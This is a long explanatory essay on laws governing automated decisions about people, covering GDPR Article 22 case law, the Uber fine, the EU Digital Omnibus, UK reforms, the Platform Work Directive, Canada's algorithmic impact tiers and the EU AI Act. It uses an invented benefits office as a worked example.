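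On 10 November Workday asked the judge to refuse a class action and break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says it "made none of the decisions", that each customer chooses which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those who joined. It adds that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. That is a reasonable point, but most applications anywhere end in rejection or silence, so the rates could still differ a lot between the two sets of employers. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and the court has not yet ruled on whether the tools discriminated.

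Private lawsuits matter more here than they used to. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump has directed federal agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws.

### Feeds, prices and offers of work

Some systems have power over people without deciding a case. A social media feed ranks posts, a shop's software sets a price for each visitor, and a delivery platform offers a job to one courier before another. An officer could not review these decisions one at a time, and the person affected may not know there was anything to challenge.

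Suppose a platform pays a courier £6 a job and starts offering her 40 jobs a week instead of 50. She loses £60 a week, or £3,120 a year, although nobody has dismissed her or cut her pay per job. If she then accepts worse jobs or works fewer hours, the software may rate her as less reliable and offer her even fewer jobs. Uber drivers have taken related complaints to the Dutch courts.

Pricing carries the danger that competitors' software will start to behave alike. Employers may not collude to set wages, but Bommasani and colleagues warn that competition for workers could weaken if rivals depend on the same vendor. They cite 2025 research by Jo and others showing that similar algorithms can reduce competition in personalised pricing.

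A feed typically predicts how likely a user is to react to each post in various ways, and adds up the predictions:

score = Σ over *k* of *w*ₖ · P(reaction *k*).

The weights *w*ₖ express the platform's objective. Suppose a like counts for 1 and a reply for 10. A pleasant post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.30. An irritating one with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply scores 0.45, so the platform shows it first. More people then see it and reply. Writers notice which posts get attention and write more like them, and the platform retrains its model on the result. The new data seem to confirm that people want irritating posts, although the original weights helped to create that behaviour.

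The same loop can also hide a good option. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of a hiring platform that stops showing a candidate because the first few recruiters scrolled past. Suppose 60% of recruiters who see Ann's profile would contact her, against 50% for Ben's. The platform shows each profile to five recruiters, then always favours the one with the better record. Ann will have the worse record at that point about 26% of the time. If two of her five recruiters made contact and three of Ben's did, the platform will keep showing Ben, whose record will drift towards 50%. Ann's will stay at 40% because no new recruiters see her profile, so the platform may never show her again.

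In simulations by Hedden and Raghavan, several separate systems were more likely than one shared system to find the better option, because each had its own chance of a lucky start. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the best objection to monoculture. They also note that large platforms already show some lower-ranked results to learn from them, and that even a little randomness can be enough to find the better option. The benefits office's random reviews also add randomness that it can learn from.

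### Experiments on feeds and the European rules

Two field experiments have measured how changing a feed's ranking affects users. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. People shown fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party, or support for undemocratic behaviour, felt about two points warmer towards that party on a 100-point scale, while those shown more felt about two points colder.

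In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but the change had no detectable effect on political polarisation. The two results are compatible because a chronological feed removes the platform's objective but not hostile posts. A two-point change is small for one person, but a platform can apply it to millions of people, and reviewing individual posts would not reveal it.

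The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates recommender systems mainly through disclosure, user choice and risk management. Online platforms must explain the main parameters of these systems in their terms and conditions, and any ways users can change them. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must also offer at least one option not based on profiling. They have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from their recommender systems, submit to independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data.

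The act lets the platform choose what its feed optimises for. The platform can still rank posts by expected replies, choose the weights, and make the profiled feed the default. It is also the first to assess its own risks. Users who want a different feed have to find the setting, and their choice has little effect on what everyone else sees.

### Correcting a shared model

Hedden and Raghavan see one clear advantage in a shared model, because discrimination may be easier to find and remove when the results depend on one ranking. With the health algorithm that predicted costs, for example, a single change of target removed most of the gap between Black and white patients.

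The pymetrics records show how a central audit can still miss racial disparities in individual positions. American regulators look for any group whose selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found that 10.6% failed the test for Black applicants, even though the vendor had tried to remove bias from each model. Those positions received more than a quarter of Black applicants' applications. New York City's guidance on auditing hiring tools appears to let vendors merge data from many employers, which would hide these failures.

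Outsiders also need access to hiring systems. Bommasani and colleagues could do this research only because pymetrics agreed to share its data, and they worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing theirs. They want legislators to consider giving researchers a right of access to these systems, as the Digital Services Act does for large platforms.

A shared model is therefore easier to correct only if somebody has the data to find the fault and the power to make the vendor fix it. If another agency has already flagged a claimant, the benefits office should find out whether the flag came from the same model, a precaution it can take by itself. If it did, the two flags are one piece of evidence, and an officer who counts them as two will be too confident that the claimant has done something wrong.

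## Legal rights against decisions made without a person

A claimant who suspects that she lost a benefit because of a shared score can do little about the vendor's model. In much of the world, though, she has some legal right against a decision that no person made.

A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing any judgement of a person's behaviour on an automated profile, but let officials and companies use one as long as it was not the sole basis for their decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, kept the weaker restriction. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has a legal effect on them or affects them to a similar degree. A *solely automated decision* is one taken without meaningful human involvement.

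### Five tests

A lawyer applying Article 22 to the benefits office would work through five questions:

1. Has the office made a decision about a particular person?
2. Did automated processing alone produce it?
3. Does it have a legal effect on the person, or a similarly significant one?
4. If so, does an exception allow it?
5. If an exception applies, are the required safeguards in place?

The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have a legal effect on someone or affect them to a similar degree. A legal effect is a change in someone's rights, such as losing a benefit or having a contract cancelled. Refusing someone a job or a loan may not change any existing right, but it can affect them just as much. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, an organisation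 cannot escape the rule by fabricating human involvement. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

Article 22 has three exceptions. Software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give their own point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

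For a public office, only the exception for authorisation by law is much use. Claimants have no contract with the office, and somebody who needs the money for rent is hardly free to refuse consent. The results for the invented office, if it were in the EU, would be roughly these:

| What happens to the claim | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|
| Software pays it | Yes, on the wording, because entitlement to a benefit is a legal effect |
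| Software puts it in the queue for review while payment continues | Probably not, since the claimant has lost nothing yet |
| Software puts it in the queue and pauses payment | Probably, at least if the claimant has no other income |
| Software suspends it | Yes |
| An officer suspends it after seeing the score | Only if her involvement is not meaningful, or perhaps if she relies heavily on the score |

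Article 22 applies to favourable decisions as well as unfavourable ones. The office would therefore need a law authorising automatic decisions even for the 9,000 claims it pays automatically, though few of those claimants are likely to complain.

### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency whose scores estimate how likely people are to repay a debt. A lender refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms and withheld the details as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

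On that view, nobody could have answered the applicant properly, because the lender had made the decision and only SCHUFA knew how the score worked.

The Court of Justice of the EU closed this gap in December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application when the applicant's score was low. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person affected never objects.

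In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Court considered who had real authority over the loan, not only who had the formal right to refuse it. But it set no numerical threshold for strong reliance on a score. A lender that refuses 98% of applicants below some score and 5% of the others seems to rely on it strongly, while refusal rates of 60% and 20% could be argued either way. Even the first pattern is not conclusive, because a careful loan officer who reads every file may agree with an accurate score.

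A second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, settled what the company must then explain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The GDPR entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that showing how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

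The benefits office could easily produce such an explanation if its model were simple. Suppose each claim starts with a score of 0.10. The model adds 0.30 if recorded earnings have doubled since last month and 0.05 if the claimant has recently moved, and the office acts on scores above 0.35. A claimant with both features scores 0.45. Without the move she would have scored 0.40 and the office would still have acted, but without the jump in earnings she would have scored 0.15. She now knows to send in the payslip showing that her employer paid two months' wages at once. A full list of coefficients would have been much less useful to her, though more complete.

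If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot make trade secrets always override the right to an explanation. A claimant may still get a clear explanation of a bad rule, because the right does not require the rule to be good.

### The fine on Uber

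On 17 August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that only one GDPR fine has been larger, the €1.2 billion Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023 for transferring data to the United States.

The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). The Dutch data protection authority took over the investigation because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands, and CNIL, the French authority, worked with it throughout.

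Uber's systems had temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, for example for seeming to take detours to raise the fare or accept trips they did not mean to complete. They had also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, sometimes permanently, according to the Dutch authority. The authority's reasoning, as CNIL summarises it, follows the tests in Article 22: no person took part in these decisions, and they affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn from the platform. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said drivers lost their income "from one moment to the next".

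Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. It told Sterling that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never made them permanent without human review, and that it never automated permanent deactivation for low ratings. However, Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reports Uber's position as being that it *no longer* deactivates accounts permanently by software alone. The two versions imply different things about what happened before 2022, when the period covered by the case ended.

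Uber also argues that few drivers were affected, since it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The fine works out to about €6.5 million for each of them. But that count covers only one year and leaves out everyone suspended on suspicion of fraud. The authority set the fine as a fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025 so that it would be significant for a large company.

Uber will appeal, and Sterling notes that appeals often reduce or overturn such fines after several years. If the decision survives, its treatment of temporary suspensions may matter more than the size of the fine. An institution could no longer assume that an automatic block is acceptable just because a person will review the case later. That would be awkward for any EU benefits agency that pauses payments on flagged claims until an officer reviews them.

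### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law. It would replace the right in Article 22 not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed if certain conditions are met. An automated decision could also count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

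EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, objects that the first change turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The Commission presents it as a clarification, and the three permitted grounds would stay the same. But courts usually read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and they might apply the conditions on a permission less strictly.

The second change would have more effect in practice. A rejected borrower can currently argue that automation was not necessary, because the bank's staff could have considered her application. Under the proposal that argument would fail, because the contract would only have to require a decision, which it nearly always does, and not a decision by software. The change would mainly help lenders, insurers and platforms, since a benefits office has no contract with its claimants.

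Supporters of the change have a fair point about scale. A phone company that handles thousands of applications a day could employ staff to read them all, but customers would wait longer and pay more, and the staff might do no better than the software. Still, the same argument would apply to most automated decisions about customers, including many that could do them serious harm.

The member states, which negotiate their position in the Council of the EU, received a first compromise text in February 2026. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure. The third draft, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in May, restored the words about a "right not to be subject to" automated decisions, along with the rights to human intervention and to contest the result. But its recital, the explanatory passage that helps courts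 to interpret an article, appears to keep the Commission's looser test for contracts. Under the recital, a company may use software alone even if a person could make the decision. If several automated methods would work equally well, the company should choose the least intrusive one, but it need not compare them with a human decision.

The right would therefore have its old wording and a wider exception. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note on the fourth draft in June, recorded no changes to the article or the recital. It also left Article 22 out of a long list of simplifications the draft would bring, which suggests that the governments no longer saw it as one of the package's main benefits.

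The presidency revised the package again before ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 179-page text that had failed to win agreement two weeks earlier. Trade secrets were among the main obstacles. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final version. Germany had wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the changes beforehand.

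The European Parliament has not agreed a position. In June two of its committees published a joint draft report that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft by the civil liberties committee, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the file. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can start only then. Until the two agree, the existing Article 22 and the Court's rulings on it still apply.

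### Britain's version

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, whereas the EU still leaves that definition to guidelines and courts. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Article 22B keeps strict limits on significant decisions that use sensitive data. Software may make these alone only with explicit consent, or if a contract or the law requires it and it also serves a substantial public interest. Software may not make any significant decision alone on the basis of "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground for purposes such as detecting crime.

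Outside those limits, an organisation with an ordinary lawful basis for using the data may leave the decision to software. Under Article 22C, it must tell people about the decision, let them make representations, have a person intervene if they ask, and let them contest the result.

| | Starting point | When software may make a significant decision alone |
|---|---|---|
| EU law now | Prohibited | Contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent |
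| Commission's proposal | Permitted on conditions | The same grounds, but a contract counts even if a person could decide |
| Council's draft of May 2026 | A right not to be subject to it | The same grounds, with the looser contract test apparently kept in the recital |
| UK law | Permitted with safeguards | Most lawful purposes, with stricter limits for sensitive data |

Suppose the benefits office lets software suspend its 1,000 highest-scoring claims, of which 300 are overpaid and 700 are correct. If officers had to consider each claim before suspending it, they would have a chance to catch all 700 mistakes. Under a system that relies on safeguards, they look only at the claims of people who ask for a review. If 70 of the 700 ask and officers correct all 70 mistakes, the other 630 are still without their money. Claimants who are ill, have poor English or do not understand the letter may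 be the least likely to ask.

A British office could not go this far with every claim, because many benefit files contain information about health or disability, and the stricter rule would then apply. For other decisions the British approach is reasonable. A customer refused a phone contract can ask for a review or try another company, and the €10 a month in the Austrian case would not justify hiring someone to read every application. The trouble is that Article 22C applies the same basic safeguards to a phone contract as to a payment that somebody lives on.

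Article 22D also allows the Secretary of State to make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to exclude or accept an officer's 30-second approval of a suspension.

China's Personal Information Protection Law lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their interests, and refuse a decision made by automated means alone. Brazil's data protection law lets people have solely automated decisions reviewed, but since 2019 the reviewer has not had to be a person. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies which significant decisions they make with the substantial help of computer programs.

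### Decisions reserved for a person

Some newer laws require a person to make particular decisions, with no exceptions for contracts or consent. These laws resemble the non-delegable core that Engin and colleagues proposed, although legislators have chosen which decisions to cover one industry at a time.

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people, such as couriers and drivers, who find work through digital platforms, whether or not they are employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. A platform could not avoid this by making drivers accept automated suspension in their contracts.

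The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee the effects of their systems. Those people must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing that job. This protection is relevant to the officer who expects more trouble for overriding a flag than for following it.

Under Article 11, workers can ask a contact person to explain a decision. The platform must give written reasons for suspending an account by the day the suspension takes effect, and must reply to a request for review within two weeks. These rights cover decisions that an automated system took *or supported*, so a platform cannot remove them by adding a person at the end of the process.

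The directive's protection is less clear for the courier who gradually gets fewer offers of work, because no single decision restricted her account. She would have to persuade a court that the gradual change was a decision and that it did her equivalent harm.

California has placed a similar restriction on ordinary employers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in October 2025. It would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relied *primarily* on the system's output, a human reviewer would have had to examine it along with other relevant information, such as personnel files or managers' evaluations. Newsom signed the bill's successor, SB 947, into law on 30 September 2026. It too requires a person's judgement in decisions to discipline or dismiss.

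The word "primarily" in the vetoed bill was meant to address a weakness in rules against relying *solely* on software, which a manager can satisfy by glancing at the software's recommendation. A rule that also covers primary reliance requires the manager to consider other information, though an employer may dispute which source mattered most.

California's rule for health insurers is more precise about what the person has to do. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna signed off more than 300,000 denials in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds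 on each. Cigna disputed the account. Nobody could read a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so a regulator could enforce California's rule against reviews that short without determining what the doctor was thinking.

Under SB 1120, software may approve treatment, but only a person may deny it. A benefits office follows the same rule if it lets software pay claims but not suspend them.

### A signature that removes rights

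Most laws on automated decisions apply only if no person was involved, or require only that a person be involved. An organisation can therefore avoid their restrictions by adding a reviewer in name only.

Suppose two offices operate in a country whose law allows automated suspension of claims and gives claimants the usual safeguards. In the first, software suspends 1,000 claims a month and the office says openly that the process is automated. Its claimants can ask for a person to look at their case and can contest the result. In the second, the software recommends the same suspensions and an officer approves each one in 30 seconds. That office can claim that a person decided, so the special rights against automated decisions do not apply. Its claimants may still have an ordinary appeal, but the office has avoided some of its obligations by adding a little over eight hours of an officer's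 work each month.

A claimant can reply that the officer's involvement was not meaningful. Uber drivers made that argument in an earlier case in the Netherlands. Uber said that its staff in Kraków had decided to deactivate several drivers for suspected fraud, and in 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted this. In April 2023 the court of appeal reversed the finding, because Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic. The drivers had no access to Uber's office, so they would probably have lost if they had needed to prove what the staff did there.

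The SCHUFA ruling may also help people challenge these decisions, since an institution that draws strongly on a score cannot always avoid the rules on automated decisions by showing that a person signed. But that case involved a score from an outside agency, so it is less certain how courts would apply the ruling to an office that builds its own model and has its own officers approve the results. They would have to decide whether to examine the score as a separate decision, or only the officer's part in the final one.

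Stricter definitions of meaningful involvement will catch the worst cases. They would not catch an officer who has enough time, authority and training but still nearly always follows the software, as research on reviewers suggests many would. A better approach is to give people rights whenever software substantially influences a serious decision, as the Platform Work Directive does with its explanations and reviews. The officer's involvement would then add protection without replacing the claimant's right to challenge the result.

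The drawback is that software has some influence on almost every decision an institution makes. A caseworker who adds up a claimant's income in a spreadsheet should not have to write a report on it. The law could exclude tools that only store information or do fixed arithmetic, and cover those that rank people, predict their behaviour or recommend what to do with them. There would be disputes over borderline cases, but a court can examine what a tool does more easily than it can establish how much thought an officer gave to a file.

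The institution should also have to prove any claim that a person made the decision. The benefits office would have to produce its records of reading times, planted mistakes and overrides. An office without these records could still use its model, but it would have to treat its suspensions as automated and give claimants every right that applies to automated decisions.

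## Laws that scale safeguards to possible harm

Several governments sort systems into *impact tiers*, categories that determine which safeguards apply based on how much harm a system's decisions could do. This avoids requiring full reasons, a right of review and an outside audit for every program that influences a decision, such as a spelling checker in a benefits office.

### Canada's questionnaire

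Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019 and applies to federal departments. It covers technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of an official making a decision about a client, so having an officer sign the decision doesn't exempt a department.

Before launching a system, the department has to complete an online questionnaire and publish the results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The risk answers add up to a raw score *R* of at most 169, and the other answers to a mitigation score *M* of at most 77. The final score is

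*R* if *M* is below 80% of its maximum, and 0.85*R* otherwise.

A department therefore needs 62 mitigation points to get the 15% deduction. The final score as a percentage of 169 determines the level. Level I (little or no impact) runs up to 25% (about 42 points), Level II (moderate) to 50% (about 84), Level III (high) to 75% (about 126), and Level IV (very high) to 100%.

The main requirements in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* are these:

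| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may decide | Software alone | Software alone | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Explanation | A general one, published | An individual one with any refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
| Outside review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's top official | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

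The Government of Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 24 June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* lists the aims as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. The draft in its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) still separated Levels II and III by who makes the final decision. It also proposed that a senior official approve systems at the two lower levels, that staff be able to override those systems, and that departments record complaints and overrides and act on what they learn.

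The important boundary for the benefits office is between Levels II and III, because software may suspend a claim on its own up to Level II, but an officer must make the decision from Level III up.

### Scoring the benefits office

If the office were a Canadian department, it would answer a questionnaire about the system. As worded in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), the questionnaire asks whether the system will make a decision or support an officer, whether the effects are reversible, and how long they could last. It also asks how seriously the decision could affect people's rights, dignity, health and finances, and what could happen to somebody the system wrongly includes or overlooks.

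If the model only chooses claims for review and payments continue, the managers can answer that it supports an officer and that its effects are brief and reversible. If it suspends claims, they should answer that it makes the decision and that some effects are hard to reverse and could last for months or years. Most of the other answers stay the same, because the model still uses personal data from several sources and its training data still reflect earlier officers' suspicion of the self-employed.

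The maximum for each area below is the official one, but the office's scores are invented:

| Area | Maximum | Model chooses reviews | Model suspends claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 11 | 13 |
| System | 17 | 6 | 6 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 8 | 8 |
| Type of decision | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Impact | 52 | 20 | 38 |
| Data | 55 | 24 | 24 |
| Total | 169 | 70 (41%) | 90 (53%) |

On these scores the review model is at Level II and the suspension model at Level III, so an officer would have to make each decision to suspend. This result is sensible but fragile.

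Suppose the office consults its lawyers, keeps an audit trail, logs overrides and trains staff about automation bias, and so earns 62 mitigation points. The suspension model's score falls from 90 to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. The software may now suspend people without an officer. Some of the measures that earned the deduction, such as training officers to resist the software's advice, do little good if no officer is deciding.

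A department's score can also be lower because it doesn't know the answer to a question, since the instructions tell it to choose the lowest-scoring option in that case. An office that has never followed up with the people it suspended doesn't know how long the harm lasts. If choosing the lowest-scoring answer took eight points off its impact score, the total would be 82, or 49%, and the model would again drop to Level II. An office that had studied its claimants and found evictions would face stricter rules than one that hadn't checked.

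The weights are also odd for a scheme meant to measure harm, because questions about data can contribute more points than questions about impact. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question would get 52 points and still need at least 33 from other areas to reach Level III. In practice, a system that harmful would probably pick up many of those points, but the scoring doesn't guarantee it. A simple fix would be to let certain answers, such as "irreversible", set a minimum level whatever the total.

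### What departments have done

Much of the published evidence on compliance comes from journalists and outside researchers. In the directive's early days, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* relayed a Globe and Mail report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which the Treasury Board itself had written. The newspaper also found that the defence department had skipped a required assessment. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* later counted 18 published assessments.

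These counts don't give a compliance rate, because nobody outside government knew how many systems needed an assessment. Canada has since published an early version of a register of its AI systems. Officials compiled it partly from the assessments and partly from access-to-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament.

Two published assessments from the department that runs Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit, show how much can depend on the person filling in the form. The same analyst completed both, for a model that sorts a backlog of old claims awaiting recalculation so that officers can focus on those where the benefit is likely to change.

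In two sets of Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the earlier project scored 27 points and was placed at Level II, which required outside review, a public notice and individual explanations of refusals. The later project scored 30 but was placed at Level I, which required none of these, because the questionnaire, and apparently its maximum score, had changed in between. According to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the Treasury Board team that oversees the process calls it a work in progress.

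The analyst also answered one question differently, saying that the first project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, which added three points, and that the second was not. An older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives a maximum of 126 points. On that scale, the second project's 30 points are 24%, and three more would have raised it to 26% and put it at Level II as well.

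The analyst may have had good reasons for both answers. An outside reviewer is the person most likely to question such answers, but the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires review only from Level II upwards. A department that wrongly scores itself below Level II therefore avoids that review.

### The European lists

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2024, relies mainly on lists of banned and high-risk uses. An organisation looks up its system's purpose in these lists instead of calculating a risk score.

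Article 5 contains the bans, most of which have applied since February 2025. Several concern decisions about people. It bans using AI to score people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. For example, a benefits office could not cut a claimant's payments because an AI system had scored them poorly for quarrelling with neighbours. Article 5 also bans using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It bans using AI to infer emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons.

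Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which Mondaq's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments to the AI Act* summarises as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, justice and border management. Essential services include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, which plainly covers the benefits office's suspension model.

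The high-risk list also includes lenders' credit scoring systems but exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*. This exception doesn't cover the managers' model, even though the model also looks for fraud, because the exception belongs to the entry on credit scoring and the entry on public benefits has no equivalent.

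### Systems that don't influence the decision

Article 6 lets a provider (usually the developer) treat a system on the Annex III list as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work a person has already finished
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
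- prepare for an assessment.

Software that turns claimants' letters into a standard format would probably qualify. A vendor might argue that a model that only chooses claims for review also qualifies, because it prepares the file for an officer.

That argument fails because the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as someone's finances, health, reliability or behaviour, which includes scoring the chance of an overpayment. The rule is strong because it covers the model that selects cases for the queue as well as the one that writes the final letter.

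The provider decides first whether the exemption applies and must document that decision. A regulator can disagree later, but by then the system may have been in use for some time.

### What high-risk status requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

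Article 26 sets duties for deployers, the act's term for organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

Article 27 requires public bodies and some private ones, including lenders, to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe who will be affected, how they could be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong. The organisation must then report the results to a regulator.

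Article 86 gives the affected person a right to a clear explanation of the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. The right covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output, so it still applies when an officer signs the decision. A claimant suspended by an officer who spent 30 seconds on her file could ask what part the score had played, without first proving that the officer's involvement was meaningless. Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital-rights group, has studied Article 86 together with the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

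None of these articles requires a person to make the decision. Under the AI Act alone, the office could let software suspend 1,000 people a month, as long as trained staff could watch it and step in. The limit on that comes from Article 22 of the GDPR.

### The 2026 amendment

Almost none of the high-risk duties apply yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. The duties for stand-alone systems in Annex III, including systems for benefits, hiring and credit, were due to start on 2 August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into products such as machinery moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

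The EU delayed these duties mainly because the technical standards were late. Morgan Lewis' *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026) explains that companies need these standards to turn broad requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight into working procedures, and that many were expected only in late 2026. Delaying a duty is fair when nobody has said how to meet it, but the delay also covers the duty to write down whom a model might harm, which a public office can do without a European standard.

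The same amendment added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act*. It also gave providers until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable labels to AI-generated content. The amendment is separate from the proposed GDPR changes, which Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed on.

### Federal and state rules in America

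The United States has no general law like the AI Act. For federal agencies, the main rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Certain uses, including decisions about federal benefits, are presumed to be high-impact, though an agency can determine that a particular system is not.

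The memorandum gave federal agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI. They must test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, and offer people a way to appeal. An agency that can't comply has to stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. That officer works for the agency that wants to use the system. The memorandum also doesn't bind states, which run most American benefits offices.

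Mondaq's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* summarises the rights that California's privacy regulations give consumers when a business uses automated technology for a significant decision, such as one about a job, a loan or housing. The business must tell consumers about the technology and give them meaningful information about its logic, inputs and outputs. In many cases it must also let them either opt out or appeal to a person. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

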